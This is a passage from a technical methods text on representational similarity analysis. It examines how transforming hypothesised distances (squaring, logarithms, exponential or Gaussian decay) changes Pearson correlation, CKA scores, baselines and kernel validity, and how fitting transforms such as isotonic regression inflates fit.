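Stretching or compressing the hypothesised distances also changes how much near and far pairs of states count in a Pearson correlation or a linear regression. Work on language models still relies on Pearson correlation. For example, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses it to compare a model's similarities with two hypotheses, one based on the meaning of the inputs and one in which all inputs with different labels are as far apart as possible.

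### How much each pair counts

We can write Pearson correlation as a weighted sum of the activation distances:

r = Σ wₖ(Dₖ − mean D) / √Σ(Dₖ − mean D)²

wₖ = (dₖ − mean d) / √Σ(dₖ − mean d)²

The weights depend only on the hypothesis. A pair whose hypothesised distance is near the mean gets little weight, and a pair at either extreme gets a lot. The squared weights add up to 1, and each one is that pair's share of the variance of the hypothesised distances. In the chain example, the shares are:

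| Hypothesis | Three neighbouring pairs together | Two two-step pairs together | Farthest pair, s0–s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| d | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| log d | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| exp(−d) | 48% | 19% | 33% |

If the network placed s0 and s3 only 1.7 apart instead of 1.95, no further than states two steps apart, the correlation would fall from 0.917 to 0.814 for d², from 0.968 to 0.894 for d, and from 0.994 to 0.951 for log d. For exp(−d), the correlation's magnitude would fall from 1.000 to 0.977. The drop for d² would be more than four times the drop for exp(−d).

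Least squares has the same weighting. If one activation distance rises, the fitted line at that pair rises by a fraction of the increase. This fraction is called the leverage, and with an intercept it equals 1/m plus the pair's share of the variance, where m is the number of pairs. For s0–s3 it is 0.82 with d² and 0.50 with exp(−d).

The differences grow with the range of distances. On a line of 16 states, there are 120 pairs:

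| Hypothesis | Share of the 15 neighbouring pairs | Share of the 21 pairs ten or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 10% | 68% |
| d | 21% | 51% |
| log d | 45% | 28% |
| exp(−d) | 77% | 6% |

A Pearson correlation with exp(−d) therefore mostly tests whether neighbours are closer together than other pairs of states. If a network placed the 16 states at equal intervals along a straight line, its distances would correlate with exp(−d) at only −0.66.

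Spearman's rho also weights the pairs, but the weights come from the ranks. In the chain example, the farthest pair accounts for 42% of the variance in the ranks whichever transform the researcher applies.

### The logarithm, its unit and its zero

Because log(cd) = log c + log d, changing the unit of distance, for example from single steps to hundreds of steps, adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the distances, so going from one step to two adds as much as going from five to ten.

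Taking logarithms can also let very small distances dominate the result. If one neighbouring pair in the chain had a hypothesised distance of 0.01 instead of 1, that pair alone would account for 80% of the variance of log d. The logarithm of zero is undefined, which is a problem for hypotheses that give two different states a distance of zero, such as two words in the same category.

Adding a tiny constant to every distance makes the logarithm computable for pairs at distance 0, but gives those pairs large negative values. The usual repair is log(1 + d), which gives 0 at a distance of 0. However, the result then depends on the unit again, because the 1 is a fixed distance. The transform is almost equal to d for distances far below 1 and to log d for distances far above 1, so the researcher's choice of unit determines how strongly it compresses the distances. In the chain example, the Pearson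 correlation is 0.974, 0.988 and 0.994 with steps of length 0.1, 1 and 10.

### The length scale of exponential decay

Exponential decay needs a length scale l, and doubling every distance has the same effect as halving l. A researcher who writes exp(−d) without a constant has set l to 1 in whatever unit the distances are in.

When l is much larger than the distances, exp(−d/l) is close to 1 − d/l. This is an affine function of d with a negative slope, so the Pearson correlation approaches that of the raw distance with its sign reversed. When l is very small, all the similarities are tiny, but those of the nearest pairs are far larger than the rest. Pearson correlation does not depend on overall scale, so only the difference between the nearest pairs and the rest affects the result. In the chain, the similarity then only distinguishes neighbours from non-neighbours.

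| Length scale l | Second gap divided by first | Pearson with D |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0 | −0.978 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.983 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −1.000 |
| 3 | 0.72 | −0.987 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.975 |
| Approaching infinity | 1 | −0.968 |

The middle column equals exp(−1/l). For log d, the ratio of the gaps is 0.58, which exponential decay matches at l = 1.87. With that l, the two hypotheses get Pearson scores of the same size for any network on a four-state chain. They differ on a longer chain, because the logarithm keeps growing while exponential decay levels off near zero. At eight steps, exp(−d/1.87) is only 0.014, so it predicts almost no difference between 8 steps and 15.

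Choosing the l that scores best on the same activations adds a fitted parameter. Many researchers instead look for a theoretical reason to expect decay, and the literature contains at least three.

### Shepard's law of generalisation

The best-known reason for using exponential decay comes from psychology. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, found that the probability of a response learned to one stimulus carrying over to another falls approximately exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in a "psychological space". Shepard inferred these distances from people's and animals' responses, not from physical measurements of the stimuli. He used nonmetric multidimensional scaling, which uses only the rank order of the response data and so does not assume an exponential shape.

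Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise why the curve should have this shape. Someone who finds that one plant is edible can infer that plants of the same kind are edible too. The kind occupies a region of psychological space that includes the first plant, but the region's size, shape and exact location are unknown. The chance that a second plant is edible is the chance that the region also includes it.

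The calculation is short in one dimension. If the region is an interval of length s that covers the first plant and is otherwise placed at random, it also covers a point at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. The next step is to average over the possible lengths. Suppose short intervals are more common than long ones, with frequencies proportional to exp(−s/l), so that the mean length is l. An interval twice as long is twice as likely to cover the first plant, so each length also gets a weight of s. The average is then

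∫ (s − d) exp(−s/l) ds, from d to ∞, divided by ∫ s exp(−s/l) ds, from 0 to ∞ = exp(−d/l)

This distribution of lengths has the highest entropy for a given mean, so choosing it assumes the least beyond that mean. According to Shepard and Kannappan, other reasonable distributions give an approximately exponential curve. The length scale is the mean size of a kind, so *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) describes it as a prior choice of scale.

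There is good evidence for the exponential law in people. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) found support for it in 605,019 human judgments of natural images. But Nosofsky (1988) found a Gaussian relation, exp(−d²/l²), in experiments where people identified and categorised stimuli. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, runs its entire analysis with both functions because Nosofsky's model uses Gaussian similarity for some kinds of stimuli and exponential similarity for others.

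With a small length scale, exponential and Gaussian decay both approach a binary measure of whether two items are neighbours. With a large one, the exponential approaches the raw distance but the Gaussian approaches the squared distance, so changing from the exponential to the Gaussian can move much of the weight from near pairs to far ones.

Shepard's law justifies exponential decay when the measured quantity is a response. If a formal model gives the psychological distances d, exp(−d/l) is a sensible prediction for a language model's similarity ratings or for how often it confuses two items. The law does not link d to the distances D between activations. If activation space plays the role of psychological space, the exponential relates D to behaviour. The researcher should then apply the decay to D and leave d raw when comparing the two, since both are distances in the same kind of space.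 *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* adds that generalisation in behaviour need not depend on neural similarity alone.

The law also doesn't specify a length scale for a network. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) analyses a system with similarities exp(−d/l), where l is the length scale. If the system can compute similarities with perfect precision, a very short length scale is best both for identifying individual items and for generalising between them. With almost any loss of precision, a longer length scale improves generalisation but makes identification much worse. The best length scale therefore depends on the task and on the network's precision.

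### Random walks on a graph

In a graph, exponential decay can come from prediction. A network that reads a random walk benefits from knowing which states are likely to come soon. The successor representation, an idea from reinforcement learning, is a table M of such expectations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, define its entries as

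M(s, s′) = the expected sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the walk visits s′, starting from s

The successor representation weights a visit three steps ahead by γ³, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B random walks of 401 observations on a graph with three communities of five states each. After about 100 steps, the model predicted a valid next state almost perfectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that correlated strongly with the successor representation.

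Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, tested the idea in people. They showed 23 participants sequences of objects that followed a hidden graph, and scanned their brains the next day while the objects appeared in random order. The version of the successor representation in their study replaces the probabilities of the walk with the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere:

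I + γA + γ²A² + γ³A³ + … = (I − γA)⁻¹

The entries of Aⁿ count the walks of n steps between two states. Garvert and colleagues mainly used a similar measure, communicability, which divides Aⁿ by n! instead of multiplying it by γⁿ and so has no free parameter. Signals in the hippocampal–entorhinal system varied with communicability, but they also varied with the number of links. Response times from a separate group of 26 people gave clearer evidence. When Garvert and colleagues predicted these times from several distances at once, communicability had a significant effect (p = 0.01) and the number of links did not (p = 0.69).

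Neither measure is simply an exponential function of d. Jing and Meister (2023), in *A fast algorithm for All-Pairs-Shortest-Paths suitable for neural networks*, show that the entry of (I − γA)⁻¹ for two states d steps apart is

γᵈ × (number of shortest paths + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 0)

The factor γᵈ is exponential decay with l = 1/ln(1/γ), so γ = 0.5 corresponds to l = 1.44. On a tree, only one shortest path joins any two states, so a small γ gives almost pure exponential decay. On a grid, the number of shortest paths varies from pair to pair, reaching 70 between opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid. Jing and Meister prove that recovering every distance by taking logarithms and rounding up requires γ to be below 1 divided by the largest number of shortest paths between any two states, which is 1/70 for this grid.

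At larger values of γ, even the order of the pairs changes. A common choice for γ is 0.85 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A, which gives 0.245 for this grid. The entry for two corners four steps apart along one side is then 0.021. The entry for a corner and a state five steps away, across two columns and three rows, is 0.055, because ten shortest paths connect them instead of one. The successor representation therefore gives the more distant pair the larger entry, which no decreasing function of d can do.

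In the chain example with γ = 0.5, the table gives 1.6 for the middle pair of neighbours, s1–s2, but 1.2 for the pairs at either end, because more walks pass through the middle. The version with probabilities is not symmetric, because a random walk at s0 must move to s1, while a walk at s1 moves to s0 only half the time. A researcher therefore has to average the two directions before comparing the table with activation distances.

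A language model might plausibly represent a graph this way because it is trained to predict what comes next. But the table's entries are not distances between activation vectors. Suppose a network stored each state's row of the adjacency version, with γ = 0.5, as that state's activation vector. The Euclidean distance from s0 would be 2.00 to s2 but only 1.79 to s3, although s3 is further along the chain. To test this hypothesis, a researcher should compute the rows and then the distances between them, instead of approximating the table with exp(−d/l).

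### When two states are already easy to tell apart

Another argument for compression is that once two states are far apart, extra distance barely helps a later stage of processing distinguish them. If each state's vector varies around its mean with equal Gaussian noise in every direction, the best possible accuracy depends only on the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Accuracy is 84% at a distance of 2, 98% at 4 and 99.9% at 6.

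Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, use this argument to propose compressing long distances. They add that there are many ways for a representation to separate two things but few ways to put them together, so long distances may differ by accident between individuals or training runs. They also propose compressing the shortest distances, where noise can outweigh the real differences.

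Lin and Kriegeskorte want to suppress differences among the shortest distances. Exponential decay exaggerates those differences, because the curve exp(−d/l) is steepest at zero. A Gaussian is flat at zero, so it fits their proposal better.

The argument also concerns measured distances, and it needs a source of noise. A later layer can in principle use very small differences for a fixed input, so the noise has to come from variation between contexts. A researcher can measure this directly by training a classifier to tell each pair of states apart and testing it on new contexts. The accuracies will level off by themselves, so the values hypothesised for them should level off too.

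### Testing whether compression helps

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested their proposal with a transform that has a lower bound l and an upper bound u (here l is not a length scale):

- GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l
- GT(d) = (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u
- GT(d) = 1 if d ≥ u

With l = 0 and u equal to the largest distance, the transform only rescales the distances. When l and u are close together, it approaches a yes-or-no threshold.

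The brain data came from 24 people who looked at 62 images of faces, objects and places. The task was to identify which of eight brain regions a person's dissimilarity matrix came from, by finding the most similar regional average from the other 23 people. A good transform should remove differences between people while keeping differences between regions. Accuracy was highest with bounds of 0.40 and 0.65, which treat the shortest 40% of distances as equal to one another and the longest 35% as equal to one another.

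However, the gain over nearly complete distances was not convincing. When Lin and Kriegeskorte compared bounds drawn at random from different parts of the range, settings close to a threshold did not differ significantly from settings close to the full distances (p = 0.434). Settings with both bounds low, which distinguish only very near neighbours from everything else, did significantly worse than either. Exponential decay with a very short length scale may therefore also perform poorly.

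They repeated the test on ten copies of an image-recognition network trained from different random starting points, this time to identify layers. With little noise added to the distances, thresholds and full distances again performed about equally well. At noise levels of 0.2 and above, the full distances did better. Under heavy noise, compression discarded information that still helped to identify the layer, even though it was meant to protect against noise.

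Discarding the extremes therefore seems to preserve most of the information that distinguishes regions or layers, but it brings no clear improvement. Both matrices in each comparison were measured and transformed in the same way, so the result may not hold when only a formal model's distances are compressed.

Lin and Kriegeskorte rank the distances before applying the bounds. Brain regions and models have no common unit of distance, so an upper bound of 5 could exclude half the pairs in one matrix and none in another. With ranks, a bound of 0.40 always refers to the shortest 40% of pairs, and squaring the distances or taking their logarithms first makes no difference. Every transformed matrix also contains the same set of values, so Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance all give the same best match.

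Ties weaken this advantage for hypotheses about graphs. Half the pairs in the chain example are one step apart, so a lower bound at 40% falls among these tied pairs, and the transformed hypothesis no longer has the same values as the transformed activation distances. For theories that predict only which states are neighbours, Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend using rho-a to compare the predicted neighbour table directly with the measured distances, which requires no bounds.

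## From distances to kernels: why alignment depends on the transform

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares kernels, which are tables of inner products between all pairs of states. A formal model supplies distances, so a researcher has to convert them to inner products before using CKA. The conversion treats the numbers it is given as squared distances. Squaring the hypothesised distances or taking their logarithms therefore changes the score, even though the pairs of states stay in the same order by distance.

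### From squared distances to inner products

For two vectors x and y,

|x − y|² = x · x + y · y − 2(x · y)

To get x · y from the squared distance, we need the squared lengths x · x and y · y, which depend on the position of the origin. Double centring places the origin at the mean of all the states. If S is the full table of squared distances, with zeros on its diagonal, the kernel is

Kᵢⱼ = −½ (Sᵢⱼ − mean of row i − mean of column j + mean of the whole table)

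In matrix form this is K = −½ J S J, where J subtracts the means. Alvarez (2026) proves in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that K equals the matrix of inner products between the centred vectors.

For the chain example with S = d², the row for s0 is 0, 1, 4, 9, with a mean of 3.5, and the mean of the whole table is 2.5. The entry for s0 with itself is −½(0 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 2.5) = 2.25. That is the square of −1.5, the position of s0 when the four states lie on a line centred at zero.

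CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such kernels, each treated as one long vector:

CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The most common version, linear CKA, uses the inner products of the activation vectors, which is equivalent to putting D² into S for the network. For the hypothesised distances, putting d² into S means assuming that the chain is a straight line, and putting in d means assuming that its steps are perpendicular.

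If the network lays out the chain as a straight line, S = d² gives a CKA of exactly 1. With S = d, the products of corresponding entries sum to 8.5, and the squared entries sum to 25 for the network and 3.25 for the hypothesis, so CKA is 8.5 / √(25 × 3.25) = 0.943. As the chain gets longer, CKA approaches 0.949.

The table gives the scores for three networks. The last column uses the activation distances from the chain example, 1, 1.7 and 1.95.

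| Values in S | At one, two and three steps | Straight line | Perpendicular steps | Chain example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 1, 4, 9 | 1 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| d | 1, 2, 3 | 0.943 | 1 | 0.984 |
| log(1 + d) | 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 | 0.859 | 0.980 | 0.953 |
| 1 − exp(−d) | 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 | 0.766 | 0.934 | 0.897 |
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.577 | 0.801 | 0.729 |

The first four rows rank the pairs identically, so Spearman's rho is 1 for all of them. In the chain example, the exponential version had the highest Pearson correlation, which rounded to 1, but here its CKA score is lower than those of d², d and log(1 + d). One reason is that linear CKA squares the activation distances. The other is that CKA is sensitive to a constant offset. Adding a constant c to the distances between different states changes K by (c/2)J, which centring cannot remove because the diagonal stays at zero. The exponential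 version's distances of 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95 place the four states almost equally far apart, which describes this network poorly.

CKA, like cosine similarity, therefore tests predicted ratios. Multiplying every entry of S by a positive constant does not change the score, but changing the ratios generally does.

### CKA as a form of RSA

*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that CKA and RSA become largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. The squared distance between items i and j equals Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the kernel matrix. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so double centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred kernel. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two double-centred tables of squared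 distances.

Double centring differs from subtracting a single mean, as Pearson correlation does. Suppose one network places three stimuli at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places them at 1, −2 and 1. The squared distances are 1, 4, 1 and 9, 0, 9 respectively. Their plain cosine similarity is 1/3 and their Pearson correlation is −1. The networks' CKA is 0 because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so neither linearly predicts the other. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), a later summary of the result, uses an example with the same two values, 0 and about 1/3, to argue that uncentred cosine scores can be inflated.

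Diedrichsen and colleagues also arrived at linear CKA, by a different route. It equals their whitened cosine similarity between lists of squared distances, provided the distances are not cross-validated and every state has equal, independent noise. Under that noise, and with no true differences between the states, the errors of two distances that share a state correlate at 0.25. With n states, the variance of the errors is largest along the direction in which all distances rise together, where it is n times the variance in most other directions.

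Whitening divides by these variances, so the average distance has much less influence than in a plain cosine, but some influence remains, whereas Pearson correlation discards the average. This remaining influence is also why CKA scores tend to be high. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that whitened cosines are often close to 1 for most models, and suggest comparing each one with a null model in which all states are equally far apart.

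### The baseline also depends on the transform

That null model is the last row of the table. Its kernel is proportional to J, and it scores 1/√(n − 1) against any straight line, or 0.577 for four states.

The same calculation gives the score of a network with no structure. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly the same distance apart, so their kernel is also close to a multiple of J. On a four-state chain, such a network scores 0.577 with S = d² and 0.801 with S = d. With 16 states, the scores are 0.26 and 0.40. With S = 1 − exp(−d/l) and a very short length scale, the score is almost 1, because the transformed distances between states are then also nearly equal.

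Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give a general formula for this baseline. They review the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA. If we shuffle the state labels at random, its expected value is

√(β₁β₂) / (n − 1)

Here β is the square of the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and it measures how many dimensions the layout effectively occupies. It is 1 for a line, 2.46 for 16 states joined by perpendicular steps, and 15 for 16 equidistant states. A transform that compresses long distances usually spreads the hypothesised layout over more dimensions, which raises its shuffled average. Comparing unadjusted CKA scores across transforms therefore favours compression when the network's geometry is high-dimensional, so researchers should report the shuffled average for each transform beside its score.

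### Which transforms describe a possible layout

The eigenvalues of K are the sums of squared coordinates along the perpendicular axes of the layout, so none can be negative. If one is, no set of points has the squared distances in S. *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) gives the matching condition on the distances, which is that S must be of negative type. This means that for any weights c₁ to cₙ that add up to zero,

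Σ cᵢcⱼSᵢⱼ ≤ 0

A ring of four states, with neighbours one step apart and opposite states two, shows how a transform can break this condition. With S = d², the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and −1, apart from the zero that centring always produces. As in the parse tree with unsquared distances, two states would have to coincide. Here s1 and s3 would both lie halfway between the other two states, although they should be two steps apart. With S = d, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0, and the states form a square with sides of length 1. Its diagonals have a squared length of 2, which is the value of S for opposite states.

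Each cell of a square grid is such a ring, so squared step counts on a grid have no exact layout either. Unsquared step counts do have one, because they equal the squared distances in a layout with perpendicular steps.

CKA can be computed even when the kernel is invalid, and *A Distance-Based Test of Association Between Paired Heterogeneous Genomic Data* (2013) defines a generalised RV coefficient for any pair of distance matrices, Euclidean or not. But the score then no longer compares two layouts. If a network places s0 and s2 at one point and s1 and s3 at another, the CKA for S = d² is −0.33, whereas the CKA between two valid kernels is never negative.

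A common repair is clipping, which replaces negative eigenvalues with zero. On the ring this changes 2, 2 and −1 to 2, 2 and 0, the eigenvalues of a square with sides of length √2. If the network's layout is a square, the score for S = d² rises from 0.943 to 1. But S = d also gives a square layout, so it already scores 1. On every ring with an even number of states, clipping the kernel for d² leaves exactly n/2 times the kernel for d, so the scores after clipping cannot distinguish the two transforms.

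In the parse tree of "The old dog barked", "dog" is at a distance of 1 from each of the other words. Clipping the kernel for d² increases these distances to 1.15, which is the same compromise as in the structural probe's unsquared loss.

Clipping can also change the order of pairs. Suppose S holds log d for the four-state chain, with zeros on the diagonal. Neighbours should then coincide, because log 1 = 0, but states two steps apart should not, and no arrangement of points can satisfy both requirements. After clipping, s1 and s2 have a squared distance of 0.27 and the other two neighbouring pairs have 0.15, although the hypothesis gives all three pairs the same distance.

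Another repair is to add a constant to every distance between different states, which preserves the order of the distances and raises each eigenvalue by half that constant. On the ring, adding 2 to the squared distances 1 and 4 gives 3 and 6, which are again the squared distances between the corners of a square. But adding a constant makes the states closer to equidistant, so it too changes the hypothesis under test.

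### Schoenberg's theorem

An exponential or Gaussian similarity is already a kernel, so it needs no S, only centring. Whether it is valid depends on the distance inside the exponential. *Geodesic Exponential Kernels* (Feragen, Lauze and Hauberg, 2014) states Isaac Schoenberg's theorem that exp(−tS) is a valid kernel for every positive t exactly when S is of negative type, that is, when S could be the squared distances of some layout.

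For hypothesised distances, the theorem has two consequences:

- exp(−d/l) is valid at every length scale if and only if some layout has D² = d.
- exp(−d²/l²) is valid at every length scale if and only if some layout has D = d.

Every tree and every rectangular grid has a layout with D² = d, so the exponential decay kernel never has a negative eigenvalue there. But the Gaussian kernel has one on the ring of four states when l exceeds 1.28, and the centred Gaussian kernel has one on the parse tree of "The old dog barked" when l exceeds 2.18.

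Da Costa, Mostajeran and Ortega (2023), in *The Gaussian kernel on the circle and spaces that admit isometric embeddings*, prove a stronger result for a continuous circle with distances measured along its circumference. For every length scale, there is a finite set of points on the circle that gives the Gaussian kernel a negative eigenvalue. They also note that the kernel becomes valid for any fixed set of points if the length scale is short enough, because its matrix approaches the identity. A researcher with a circular hypothesis, such as the months of the year, can therefore check the eigenvalues for the states in use. Measuring distances straight across the circle instead of around it makes the Gaussian valid at every length scale, but changes the hypothesis.

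Exponential decay can also fail. One example is a graph of five states in which two states each have an edge to all of the other three, and there are no other edges. The kernel for S = d has an eigenvalue of −0.2, so no layout has D² = d. The centred version of exp(−d/l) also has a negative eigenvalue when l exceeds 2.97.

The transform log(1 + d) is valid whenever d is, because it is a sum, with positive weights, of terms of the form 1 − exp(−td). Each term is of negative type by Schoenberg's theorem, and so is their sum. The plain logarithm of a valid distance can be invalid, as the chain shows.

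### Short and long length scales

When the length scale l is large, the centred kernel for exponential decay is nearly proportional to the one for raw distance (S = d), and the centred Gaussian kernel is nearly proportional to the one for squared distance (S = d²). Exponential decay then implies that the steps between states are perpendicular to one another, while a Gaussian implies that the states lie on a straight line. When l is very small, both kernels approach the identity matrix, which becomes J after centring, and both imply that all states are equally far apart.

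For the four-state chain, the CKA scores are:

| Length scale l | Straight line, exponential | Straight line, Gaussian | Perpendicular steps, exponential | Perpendicular steps, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.943 | 1 | 1 | 0.943 |

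All of these kernels rank the pairs in the same order at every positive length scale l. If the network has perpendicular steps, the Gaussian's score peaks at 0.988, at a length scale of about 2, then falls back to 0.943. A high score at an intermediate length scale therefore doesn't identify the layout.

CKA can also apply a Gaussian kernel to the activations, and Alvarez shows how quickly the result approaches linear CKA as the kernel widens. With the width σ measured in units of the median distance, the difference shrinks at least as fast as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance divided by the median. For the straight four-state chain, ρ is 3/1.5 = 2. A data set with a few very distant points has a larger ρ and may need a much wider kernel before Gaussian and linear CKA agree.

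*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) set σ to a fraction of the median distance and found similar results for Gaussian and linear kernels in most experiments. The limit for wide kernels does not guarantee agreement at those widths. The experiments also used the same kind of kernel for both networks, but a researcher testing a formal model often transforms only the hypothesis. The table shows how much that can matter.

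Gaussian CKA can also be expressed in terms of distances. Williams points out that it equals centred RSA on the values 2 − 2k, where k is the Gaussian similarity. These values rise with distance and then level off, much like the transform that Lin and Kriegeskorte proposed to suppress differences among long distances.

### Distance correlation

A related statistic, distance correlation, puts unsquared distances into S on both sides. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) designed it in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* to detect any kind of dependence between two random vectors, including relations that rise and then fall. It is the square root of the cosine between the two double-centred tables of Euclidean distances. In the population, it is zero only when the two vectors are independent. Linear CKA lacks this property because, for two single variables, it equals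 the square of Pearson's r, which can be zero even when one variable determines the other.

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that distance covariance, the unnormalised version of distance correlation, is a case of the kernel statistic in the numerator of CKA. The result holds for any distances of negative type, which include both Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances.

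For a chain on a straight line, the hypothesised distances equal the activation distances (D = d), so the distance correlation is 1 if both are entered unsquared, and linear CKA is 1 if both are entered squared. If a researcher enters raw steps as the hypothesised distances but the program squares the activation distances, as linear CKA does implicitly, that mismatch alone lowers the score to 0.943.

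Distance correlation can still distinguish layouts, but only slightly. If the network's steps are perpendicular, so that D = √d, comparing D with the raw step distance d gives a cosine of 0.960 and a distance correlation of 0.980. Distance correlation is the square root of the cosine, which raises every score between 0 and 1, so it is not directly comparable with CKA.

### Linear kernels, Gaussian kernels and neighbours in practice

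*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares these choices on real networks. It tests the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve, using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs. It scores each model pair on its best-matching layers, then calibrates the score by shuffling which text goes with which image and repeating the whole layer search, so that a score no better than chance becomes zero.

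Besides linear and Gaussian CKA, the study uses mutual nearest neighbours, which is the average share of an item's k closest items that two networks have in common. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Linear CKA with a correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
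| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA came from its baseline, which rises with the width of the networks and the number of layers searched. After calibration, similarity between the models remained statistically significant, but CKA no longer increased systematically with scale. The neighbour measure has a low baseline of k/(n − 1), about 1% here, and its trend with scale remained.

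The study also varied the width of the Gaussian. At σ = 2 and σ = 5, alignment was significant, but its trend with scale flattened after calibration. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 but calibrated scores were about zero. Alignment between most pairs of models at this width did not differ significantly from chance. The paper concludes that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on exactly how close those neighbours are.

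The results for the narrow kernel are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. As l approaches zero, any two Gaussian kernels approach the same matrix, so raw scores are inevitably near 1 and only the few closest pairs of items can change them. The networks might agree about somewhat longer distances within a neighbourhood without this test detecting it. The results for mutual nearest neighbours do not have this problem.

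Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the order of the distances from each item, so every strictly increasing transform leaves it unchanged. A researcher could use it to test a formal model without choosing a transform, but tied distances can force an arbitrary choice of neighbours. An interior state on a square grid has four neighbours one step away and up to eight states two steps away, so k = 4 gives a definite set of neighbours, but k = 5 requires an arbitrary choice among the states two steps away. A corner state has only two adjacent states, so even k = 4 requires an arbitrary choice.

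## Chosen and fitted transforms: the freedom they add and how to account for it

A researcher who uses Pearson correlation, linear regression or CKA has to choose a transform, and can do so after seeing which one scores best. The score then depends on the search as well as on the formal model. Readers cannot tell from a correlation of 0.95 whether the researcher tried one transform or fifty.

### From one fixed transform to any rising curve

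Ways of choosing a transform differ in how much the activations can influence it. A researcher can fix one transform before measuring anything, or try several and report the best. They can also fit the constant in a family such as dᵖ or exp(−d/l) to the activations. A monotone spline, which is a smooth curve that never falls and is made of a few polynomial pieces, has several coefficients to fit. Isotonic regression has the most freedom, because it finds the best fit among all non-decreasing step functions.

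In the chain example, the options give these scores:

| Transform | What the activations determine | Size of the Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance, fixed beforehand | Nothing | 0.968 |
| Best of d², d, log d and exp(−d) | Which of the four to use | 0.99998 |
| exp(−d/l) with a fitted length scale | The value of l, here 0.97 | 1 |
| Monotone spline | A few coefficients | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | One value for each different distance | 1 |

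The perfect scores are weak evidence because the chain has only three different distances and the fitted exponential has three adjustable numbers (a slope, an intercept and a length scale). It would fit equally well for any three activation distances in which the second gap is positive but smaller than the first, such as 1, 1.5 and 1.6. Readers can't tell this from a report that gives only "r = 1.00 with exponential decay".

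Fitting a single constant, the exponent p in dᵖ, also searches over three of the four usual transforms and everything between them. Setting p = 1 gives the raw distance and p = 2 gives the squared distance. As p approaches 0, dᵖ approaches the logarithm, apart from an affine change that does not affect Pearson correlation.

### How isotonic regression works

Isotonic regression needs no formula for the curve. The researcher sorts the pairs of states by hypothesised distance and averages the activation distances of any pairs that tie. Wherever an average is lower than the one before it, the procedure merges the two groups and assigns them their joint mean, repeating until no value is lower than the one before it. For example, the activation distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.2, 1.9 and 1.8 become 1.0, 1.3, 1.3, 1.85 and 1.85. This fit has three distinct values and an R² of 0.96.

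The method entered the study of similarity through nonmetric multidimensional scaling. Shepard published a program for this in 1962, and in 1964 Joseph Kruskal turned the task into an explicit least-squares problem. Kruskal's procedure fits a non-decreasing function from people's dissimilarity ratings to the distances between the points, measures the remaining error, moves the points to reduce it, and repeats. In RSA, the network determines the activation distances and the formal model determines d, so the points cannot move and only the function needs fitting.

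### How well it fits noise

Suppose the 45 measured distances among ten states are independent normal noise, unrelated to the hypothesis, and no two hypothesised distances are equal. A straight line fitted to the measured distances has an intercept and a slope. The intercept accounts for the mean, which R² excludes, and the slope fits one of the remaining 44 dimensions of variation. The expected R² is therefore 1/44, or 2.3%.

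Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters, but *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) describes the number of different fitted values, or steps, as a measure of its effective dimension. For pure noise, the expected number of steps is the harmonic number

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 45 values this is 4.39. Subtracting one for the mean gives an expected R² of

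(H₄₅ − 1) / 44 = 3.39 / 44 = 7.7%

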